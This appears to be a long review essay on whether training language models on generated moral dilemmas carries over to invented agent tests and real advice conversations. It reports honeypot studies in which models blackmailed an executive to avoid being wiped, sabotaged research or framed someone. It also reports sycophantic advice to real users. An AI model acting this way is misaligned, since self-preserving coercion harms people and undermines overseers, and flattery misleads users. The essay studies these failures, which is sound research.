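A model that improves on cases much like its training cases may have learned only the habits of whoever wrote them. A good result therefore proves more when the test is further from the training. From nearest to furthest, researchers can use:

1. New cases from the same source. The stories are new, but the format, the style and usually the labels come from the same generator or collection.
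2. Other written benchmarks. Somebody else wrote the cases, perhaps for a different purpose, but the model still only has to give an answer. Some of these cases are real, such as forum posts, although nobody is waiting for the model's advice.
3. Invented situations in which the model must act. The model has a job to do and an opportunity to do wrong, and nobody asks it a moral question.
4. Real conflicts. A person with something to lose asks for help, or a software agent runs into a moral problem during real work.

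This order is rough, since a model might do worse on an unfamiliar benchmark than on an invented situation. But success on new cases from the same source is weak evidence of how a model will handle real conflicts, and most experiments end well before testing that.

### New cases from the same source

Poole and Jahanbakhsh wanted a model to give advice that fits the user's own priorities. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on most of their 1,501 generated scenarios. For each of 19 values (a finer version of Schwartz's ten), they made pairs of answers, one that strongly expressed the value and one that didn't. They then trained a small add-on for each value that makes the model prefer answers that strongly express it.

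To choose add-ons for a particular user and scenario, their system gives each value *v* a score,

*s*ᵥ = *u*ᵥ × *r*ᵥ.

Here *u*ᵥ is how far the user's questionnaire rating of the value is above or below their own average, and *r*ᵥ is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how relevant the value is to the scenario. The system uses the add-ons for the two values with the highest scores.

The researchers tested this on scenarios they had held back, using the questionnaire answers of 152 Americans. Another model rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The researchers compared these ratings with the user's own ranking, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. The original model scored 0.13 and the trained one 0.38. Telling the original model in its prompt which two values to favor, and which to give less weight, worked almost as well, at 0.37. The trained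 model scored 0.52 when it was also given the prompt.

The combination lowered ratings of the replies' logic. A model that judged them on a five-point scale gave them 3.4 on average, compared with 4.0 for the original model's replies. Ratings from people, who scored only a sample, fell less, from 4.1 to 3.9. The advice was hardest to fit to users who care most about power, status and achievement, perhaps because developers have already trained models to be cautious and considerate.

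The same process produced the training and test scenarios, so this kind of test is the closest to the training conditions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that the gains may not extend to the full variety of real requests for advice.

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) describes its test cases as "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training cases, but here too both sets come from the same source. An and Du used reinforcement learning to make a small Qwen model follow one moral theory at a time, with cases from MoralChoice, the collection of two-option scenarios that Shaw and colleagues also used. Claude Sonnet 4 worked out which option would be favored under each of three theories: utilitarianism (based on results), deontology (based on duties) and virtue ethics (based on character). An and Du kept 171 scenarios on which the theories disagreed, trained on the first 119 and tested on the last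 50.

During training, the model earned three points for choosing the option its assigned theory favored and up to two more for using words associated with that theory. It lost one point for choosing the other option and three for an unclear answer. The vocabulary bonus was too small for a wrong choice to score higher than a right one, but a model assigned utilitarianism was still rewarded partly for sounding like a utilitarian.

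To score the result, let *s*₁ be the share of cases in which the model picks the option favored by the theory of interest, and *s*₂ and *s*₃ the shares for the other two theories. The model's score for the first theory is

*e*^(*s*₁/*τ*) / (*e*^(*s*₁/*τ*) + *e*^(*s*₂/*τ*) + *e*^(*s*₃/*τ*)),

where *τ* is a positive number that controls how much the formula magnifies differences. Training for utilitarianism raised that theory's score from 0.207 to 0.964, and training for deontology raised its score from 0.207 to 0.657. Virtue ethics began at 0.586, and training never improved it.

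A score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model chose the utilitarian option 96% of the time. If *τ* were 0.1, a model that picked the utilitarian option in 70% of cases and each of the others in 40% would score 0.91. An and Du also report the best score at any point in training, measured on the same 50 test scenarios, which inflates the results. The score for deontology peaked halfway through training and then fell.

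### From generated cases to human-written ones

*Geometry of Values* used its GPT-4o dilemmas to train two small Llama models to put one value ahead of another, such as honesty ahead of justice. Before training, the models mostly picked whichever option came first. Afterward, they chose the intended option in more than 98% of new GPT-4o dilemmas and more than 90% of 60 dilemmas written by people.

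This shows that the models had learned more than GPT-4o's phrasing. But six peers wrote the 60 dilemmas on request, using the same pairs of values and the same two-option format. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because the set is so small.

High accuracy here shows only that a model applies the ranking its trainers chose, not that it has good judgment. The researchers could reverse that ranking by adjusting the model's internal numbers, and the reversed models kept most of their accuracy. A model that puts justice ahead of honesty can therefore score nearly as well as one that does the opposite.

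The rankings also failed to combine. We would expect someone who puts honesty ahead of justice, and justice ahead of autonomy, to put honesty ahead of autonomy. But when the researchers added together the changes that produced the first two preferences, the model answered nearly at random on the third pair. Training one model on all three pairs might work better, but training on each pair separately evidently doesn't produce the consistent priorities needed for a conflict among several values.

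### Training a model to argue better

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, an October 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, tests a small model on several benchmarks that differ much more from its training. The researchers thought that a model that argues well might also judge well. A larger model extracted 185 conflicts from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and 156 passed the logic check they also used on generated dilemmas. The researchers posed each of these 156 conflicts under five moral theories, which gave 780 training prompts.

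For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and then acted as its own judge. It compared all 28 possible pairs of answers, each pair in both orders, and decided which answer argued better. If it changed its mind when the order changed, the comparison counted as a tie. A statistical model turned the wins and ties into a strength for each answer, and a penalty for unusual length gave the final reward *r*. The training signal for answer *i* was the difference between its reward and the average reward of the other seven:

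*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (sum of the other seven rewards) / 7.

Training made answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. The procedure used no information about which verdict was right, so the model could improve its reward only by arguing in a way it already found convincing.

The researchers then used MoralChoice and a set of fables with known morals. They also used the forum posts from ELEPHANT, which test for moral sycophancy and framing acceptance, among other things.

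| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice avoids direct guidance | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Framing acceptance | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct moral chosen for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model was more decisive and steadier, but its judgment didn't improve. It still cleared both sides of the same quarrel of blame almost as often as before, accepted users' assumptions slightly more often, and did slightly worse on fables. The model scored its own answers for directness and for accepting users' assumptions. When a larger model scored the same answers, it found this acceptance far more common, rising from 54.3% before training to 58.6% after.

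During training, the model began to use "must" and "should" much more and "because" and "though" less. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will adopt the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplies. Even the gain in consistency was narrow. When the trained model judged which of two human-written arguments was better, its choice changed with their order in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training.

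The gains may not have required training. When the researchers put four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt, its verdicts changed with the order of the options in only 2.1% of cases, and moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%. But framing acceptance rose to 29.0%, so the prompted model wasn't a sound adviser either.

### Do conflicts from novels teach more than generated ones?

In one comparison run, the researchers replaced the conflicts from novels with generated dilemmas. The resulting model was about as consistent as the main model, which was trained on novels, but its rate of moral sycophancy was 4.6 percentage points higher. Another comparison run kept the novels but used the reward to shape both the visible answer and the reasoning that the model writes first, whereas the main run's reward had shaped only the answer. That model was 3.7 points more sycophantic than the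 main one, which weakens the evidence against generated dilemmas, since sycophancy rose by nearly as much without them.

The researchers had decided to attribute an effect to a change only if the run with that change differed from the main run and the other comparison run didn't. They therefore don't attribute the extra sycophancy to the generated dilemmas. The only effect they attribute to the source of the dilemmas is that the model trained on generated ones avoided direct guidance 5.6 points more often.

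The researchers are right to be cautious, but the generated dilemmas may still have increased sycophancy. Both changes may really increase it, or the main run may have scored unusually low by chance. The researchers can't tell which, because they trained only one model in each condition. Their margins of error account for variation between test posts but not between training runs.

The novels are also a weak substitute for real disputes. Novelists invented these conflicts, and a language model then cut each one down to a few sentences of context, a question, two named values and a short quotation. Even Jean Valjean's long history with the law would have ended up about as long as a generated dilemma. The comparison therefore tests whether it matters who invented the plot, and is much weaker evidence of what a model could learn from a full account of a quarrel or a court file.

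### Training on advice, testing on action

The best evidence that generated dilemmas can change a model's behavior comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes how the company dealt with a problem in its Claude 4 models. In invented tests, the models sometimes did serious wrong to reach a goal or avoid a shutdown. In one test, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

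Kutasov and colleagues think gaps in earlier safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. The model seems to have treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in fiction might. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on cases much like the tests. They generated thousands of situations in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it didn't. This reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three honeypot tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Selecting transcripts with the automated scoring system from Anthropic's regular training worked even less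 well.

The researchers then changed the training answers by giving the model extra instructions while it generated them, for example to oppose deception and to be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. In the new answers, the model still refused to misbehave but was more likely to explain why. In one transcript from the original set, a model that inspects damaged fishing boats discusses at length the risk of losing a contest to a rival system, then rejects sabotage in a couple of sentences. In one from the new set, a model reasons that changing performance data would be falsification, that the contest is nonetheless unfair, and that it should object openly through proper channels. Training on the new answers reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

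Next, the researchers moved the dilemma from the model to the user. In their "difficult advice" data, a person could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude what to do. They produced the data in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
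3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, the words and word fragments in which models process text.

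| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More cases like the tests, with ethical reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | Not stated | 2% |
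| Difficult advice without step 6 | Not stated | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice had about the same effect as training on 85 million tokens of cases that closely resembled the tests. The advice training changed how the model acted, even though the advice data contains only conversation and the tests require the model to act without being asked for its moral opinion.

Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote this data and was trained on it. It could evidently produce good answers when given the relevant guidance and a chance to revise. The training made it behave the same way without either.

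The advice data also seems to have improved behavior outside these three tests. The model trained on it did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior than the models trained on cases like the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases. Training on near-copies of a test can therefore improve a model's results on that test while leaving much of the misbehavior the test was meant to detect.

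Generated text other than dilemmas helped too. In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described difficult conversations with users. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

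*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) adapted the method to small open models. Lowet and Kurzeja made one set of advice conversations and stories from Claude's constitution and another, by nearly the same process, from a handbook on careful work, which had no moral content. They then subtracted the effect of training on the second set from the effect of training on the first. The remaining effect still made the models much less likely to leak embarrassing information in invented agent tests, so the benefit can't come only from practice with long, careful answers by Claude.

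All these tests also used invented situations. Anthropic made up the company, the emails and Kyle's affair, and the broader assessment was automated. The advice data contains no honeypots, so it probably didn't just teach the model to recognize them. But the experiments show transfer only from one kind of invented situation to another, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover.

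The advice data also covers a narrow part of moral life. Its principles and scenarios stem from the worry that a model might take extreme action to advance its own interests. One transcript, picked at random, involves the security of a regional power grid. Better conduct in the honeypot tests is weak evidence of how the model would advise a couple who have argued for years about money.

### Did realistic questions matter?

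Step 4 of Anthropic's method was partly meant to make the generated messages more lifelike. According to the instructions for improving them, users in the drafts introduce themselves by name, open with "Hi there", and write long, well-organized messages with far more context than most people would give. Much the same faults make other generated dilemmas look artificial.

Leaving out the step that made the questions more lifelike raised misbehavior from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewriting of the answers raised it to 19%, not much better than with no training at all. On these tests, the quality of the answers therefore mattered much more than how lifelike the questions were.

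The result for the questions has limits, since further improvement is hard to detect when misbehavior is already close to zero. The rewriting may also have left the messages fairly artificial. In the power-grid transcript, the user explains that staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, and that attackers are exploiting the delay. The user also recalls an automated response in 2019 that cut power to 47,000 customers, describes the board's fears, and asks for a new threshold. The message is thorough and orderly, even though the user says the problem has been keeping them up at night. The honeypot tests may be just as tidy, in which case practice with rambling messages would do little to improve a model's results on them. Tests with real users who leave out their own part in a quarrel would better show whether that practice helps.

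The importance of step 6 is also a little puzzling. For the cases like the tests, temporary instructions were enough to reduce misbehavior to 3%. The difficult advice had such instructions too, in step 5, but they hardly helped without the final rewriting. One possible explanation is that the set of cases like the tests was about ten times as large and much closer to the tests, so weaker answers could still teach the model what to do.

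### Should developers train on generated dilemmas?

A developer who wants to prevent rare and serious misconduct has little choice but to use invented dilemmas. Few real records exist of an AI deciding whether to blackmail the person about to shut it down, and nobody should wait for more. Real records of human conflicts also seldom contain the kind of answer that Anthropic's results suggest is important. Forum accounts come with votes and short comments from strangers, and court judgments settle legal questions. If a good answer matters far more than a lifelike question, it is reasonable to invent the question and work hard on the answer. The benefit can also extend well beyond the format of the training data, as the honeypot tests show.

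If the answers account for most of the training effect, their faults matter too, and a language model usually writes them. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on generated transcripts of software agents, some of which took hostile actions such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit concludes that screening out the harmful actions isn't enough, because the tendencies of the model that wrote the transcripts can survive inspection and later appear as unrelated misbehavior. Transcripts that were harmless from the start had a much smaller effect. Choosing a well-behaved model to write the data therefore reduces the risk, but checking its output may not reveal the remaining faults.

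A second objection is that a model could train on thousands of generated dilemmas without needing to consider what the other person would say or whether the user has misunderstood the problem, because the narrator usually supplies the relevant facts and can be trusted. Framing acceptance rose slightly in Google DeepMind's experiment, which fits this objection, but it also rose with conflicts from novels, and the reward for confident argument may have caused the increase.

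Careful answers can make up for some of this. In the power-grid transcript, Claude doesn't accept that the choice is between a 10% threshold and one of 20% or 25%. It asks what went wrong in 2019, suggests different rules for reversible and irreversible measures, and points out that the approval process could be faster. If the answer to an invented case questions the user's framing, a model trained on it can learn to do the same. It is harder to see how the model would learn to notice a fact that the case's writer left out.

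The evidence favors using generated dilemmas with carefully reasoned answers to train agents that might otherwise misbehave. There is much less evidence on whether this training helps people who want help with their own conflicts. A company with a deployed system can check its training against real conversations, but none of these experiments did. Google DeepMind came closest by using real forum posts, and moral sycophancy barely changed there.

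## What conversations with deployed systems show

Anthropic made such a check in spring 2026. Its researchers looked for faults in advice Claude had given real users, generated training cases that reproduced the situations where those faults occurred, and tested the next models on real conversations.

### What people ask for

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. The researchers used a classifier model to identify 37,657 conversations (about 6%) in which people asked what they themselves should do. Requests for facts or general opinions didn't count. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

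Ethics was one of the nine categories. Anthropic's post gives no figure for it, but its share must be below 11%, because finance was the fourth-largest category. It may be far lower, since ethics isn't among the chart labels that Dogra (2026) lists in *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude*. If the researchers counted it under "other", it made up no more than about 2%.

The classifier put each conversation into a single category according to its most prominent topic, so a low figure for ethics doesn't show that value conflicts are rare. Someone who wonders whether to take a better job far from an ailing father has a value conflict, but the classifier would probably file the question under careers. A question about lending money to an unreliable brother would go under finance.

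Poole and Jahanbakhsh found value conflicts in a quarter of the 92 requests for advice in their WildChat sample. If the same share applied to Anthropic's sample, about 9,400 of the 37,657 conversations would involve one. That is a rough guess, since the margin of error for a sample that small runs from 17% to 35%. The real share could also be higher, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh looked only at the opening message and counted a conflict only when the values came from different quarters of Schwartz's circle.

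Value conflicts are much easier to find in generated dilemmas than in real users' requests. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) took 200 everyday dilemmas from MoReBench, a test in which experts wrote down what good reasoning about each case should consider. In 113 of them, the experts described the problem as a conflict "between" two things, such as refilling a filter that housemates share and getting to work on time. A real user with this problem might ask only how to stop being late, and mention the housemates in passing or not at all.

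### Which values come up in use

People also often don't tell a chatbot what they value. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, took 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for judgment as well as facts. Users stated no value explicitly in 54.9% of these.

The researchers then had a model label the values that seemed to guide Claude's answers. If a user complained about being in the wrong role at work, the model would label advice to reshape the role as personal agency and advice to use it to build new skills as professional growth. The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Other values depended on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately often in relationship advice.

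This list doesn't rank Claude's values, because Claude can usually express one value without giving up another. For example, a thorough answer about a cover letter needn't be any less honest. Generated dilemmas force a choice between two values, so they can measure a preference that ordinary conversations may never reveal. But that preference may have little influence on most of what a model does.

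When values clashed in these conversations, the clash was often between the user and Claude. Claude resisted the user's values in 5.4% of conversations, usually most strongly when people wanted harmful or unethical content. It reframed the user's values in another 6.6%, acknowledging the concern but suggesting a different way to look at it. Reframing was more typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where people are more likely to be torn between two things they care about. Most of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

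### One-sided stories and pushback

In the guidance study, Anthropic used another classifier to look for sycophancy. It checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. The classifier labeled Claude sycophantic in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations were common enough to make up about a third of the sycophantic ones.

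In some conversations, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. In others, it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when a user objects and it has heard only one side.

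However, pushback probably explains little of the difference between relationships and other subjects. If those two rates held for every subject, Claude would be sycophantic in 10.4% of conversations if users pushed back in 15% of them, and in 10.9% if they pushed back in 21%. More frequent pushback would add only half a percentage point, while the sycophancy rate for relationships was 16 points above the average. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, or something else about them, such as a long and one-sided opening story, leads Claude to agree.

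Generated dilemmas rarely test how a model responds when a user keeps asking or objects to its answer. Half of the 200 cases in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* have a median length of 353 characters, and the other half 1,611. By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of Claude conversations about romantic relationships that ran from 15 to more than 200 exchanges, in which users kept asking whether they were wrong or whether their partner was manipulating them. The narrator of a generated dilemma asks once and doesn't return to complain that the model took his wife's side or to give more examples of how unfair she is. A model could therefore answer thousands of these dilemmas sensibly and still give way the second time a user objects.

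### From real conversations to generated cases and back

To create training data for relationship guidance, Anthropic's researchers identified how people had pushed back in conversations where Claude became sycophantic, for example by criticizing its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They then generated scenarios built around these patterns. The model in training wrote two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each answer followed Claude's constitution.

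The researchers tested the new model on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model received part of each conversation, with the earlier replies presented as its own, and wrote the next reply. This makes the test harder, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said.

Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship guidance. It was also less sycophantic across guidance as a whole, although the new training scenarios were only about relationships. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic trained on the same kind of data, improved too.

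In one test conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, switched its answer back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation, which the user hadn't asked about.

This is the closest evidence so far that training on generated cases can improve advice about real conflicts. Real people wrote the test messages about their own lives and chose what to leave out. But they never saw the new answers, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted them or kept objecting until the model changed its advice.

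Anthropic acknowledges that the study can't show how much the generated scenarios contributed. Many things change from one model to the next, and the researchers had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the scenarios for comparison. The graders were also models, which can misjudge conversations, and the researchers checked only a small subset by hand. The study covers only users of Claude's chat service, who don't represent the general population.

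The choice of test conversations may also have made the new models look less sycophantic than they are. Even if Opus 4.7 were just as sycophantic as its predecessors overall, but in different conversations, it would do better than they did on a set made up of their failures. Testing old and new models on a random sample of guidance conversations would avoid this problem.

It is also unclear whether copying real pushback caused the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues found in "Teaching Claude Why" that more lifelike user messages made little measurable difference in honeypot tests. The relationship scenarios copied how users behave during an argument as well as how they write, which could well matter more for advice. To find out, Anthropic would have to train another model on similar scenarios in which the user accepts the first answer.

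### Advice about people's own conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used three experiments to test whether sycophantic advice affects people. Some of them had also worked on ELEPHANT. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. On 2,000 forum posts in which readers had blamed the writer, the models endorsed the writer's behavior in 51% of cases.

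The Decoder describes one example, in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a single reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that did one or the other. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior. The table shows how much higher or lower the average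 ratings were after endorsement than after disapproval.

| Conflict | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, first experiment | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, second experiment | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

A chatbot's endorsement made people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends even when the conflict was their own. Both effects were smaller than in the imagined conflicts, and the effect on willingness to make amends was less than half as large. Vignettes may therefore exaggerate how easily a chatbot can sway someone. People who have lived through a quarrel already have an opinion about it, while someone who has just read about one has little besides the chatbot's response to judge it by. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer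 in all of the imagined conflicts, whereas some people who described their own were presumably in the right.

The researchers had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore compare endorsement with disapproval and don't show how either compares with getting no advice. Feeling less like apologizing would also be reasonable for someone who had done nothing wrong, and the researchers heard only one side of the real conflicts.

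Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may explain the effect. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more inclined to use the same model again. Developers who train a model on users' ratings could therefore make this problem worse.

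Using people's own conflicts also makes their answers hard to compare, because each participant brings a different one. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which found that using language models temporarily shifts people's priorities toward personal concerns, avoided participants' own dilemmas for this reason. Everyone instead gave advice on the same three Reddit posts, about a career, a family and a household, so nobody in the study faced the consequences of the advice.

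### What people do after the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined what people did after conversations with AI. The researchers, mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people to represent the British public. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies.

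Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said they had followed the suggestions they received. Part of the first figure may therefore reflect how readily people follow any suggestion from a chatbot, or say they did. People were not much more careful when more was at stake, since 62% of those with the most severe problems still reported following the advice.

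However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

In the British study, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse right afterward than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed advice reported greater gains in well-being than people who didn't. This was also true in the hobby group, so the effect probably wasn't specific to advice about personal problems.

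We can learn little from these results about value conflicts specifically, because the study didn't separate them from problems such as how to get more exercise. Most of the problems had fairly low stakes, the conversation was a single session, and the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies. Well-being is also a poor measure of moral advice. A woman who admits to a friend that she lied may feel worse for weeks and still be glad she confessed. The friend's well-being matters too, but the researchers surveyed only the people who had talked to the chatbot.

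Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of what people had done. They were studying "disempowerment", which they define as a person ending up with false beliefs, making moral judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for this, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of use, so an average over all conversations would hide most of the problem.

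Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. A typical complaint was "it wasn't me". The researchers found evidence of such actions, which people later recognized as not their own, in only 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270.

At the time, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment positively more often than average. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on the model's drafts or decisions.

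### What a transcript leaves out

A chat transcript, like a forum account, gives only one side of a conflict. Sharma and colleagues found that when users left moral judgments to Claude, it often judged the character of absent people, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Readers can see that Claude had too little evidence for such verdicts, but they can't tell whether the verdicts were wrong, since some of those partners may have been abusive. A sycophancy classifier has the same limit, because it can detect unjustified confidence but can't check the verdict against the facts.

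Transcripts also usually end before the person acts. The roughly 270 cases of regret are a lower bound, because they include only people who recognized a mistake and returned to the same conversation to mention it. The researchers found no clear case of someone adopting a moral judgment that wasn't their own. But a person who has absorbed Claude's opinion of her husband may believe she always held it, and so would have no reason to report it.

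Anthropic found that 22% of the people who asked for guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional. Others said they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. The transcripts don't show whom people would have asked instead, or whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Anthropic suggests interviewing users afterwards, which would help show what happened next, but the other person's side would still be missing unless they were interviewed too.

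Researchers outside the companies can rarely study these conversations. WildChat is public, but the large samples of Claude conversations are available only through Anthropic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026) describes a pilot with three outside groups: a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.
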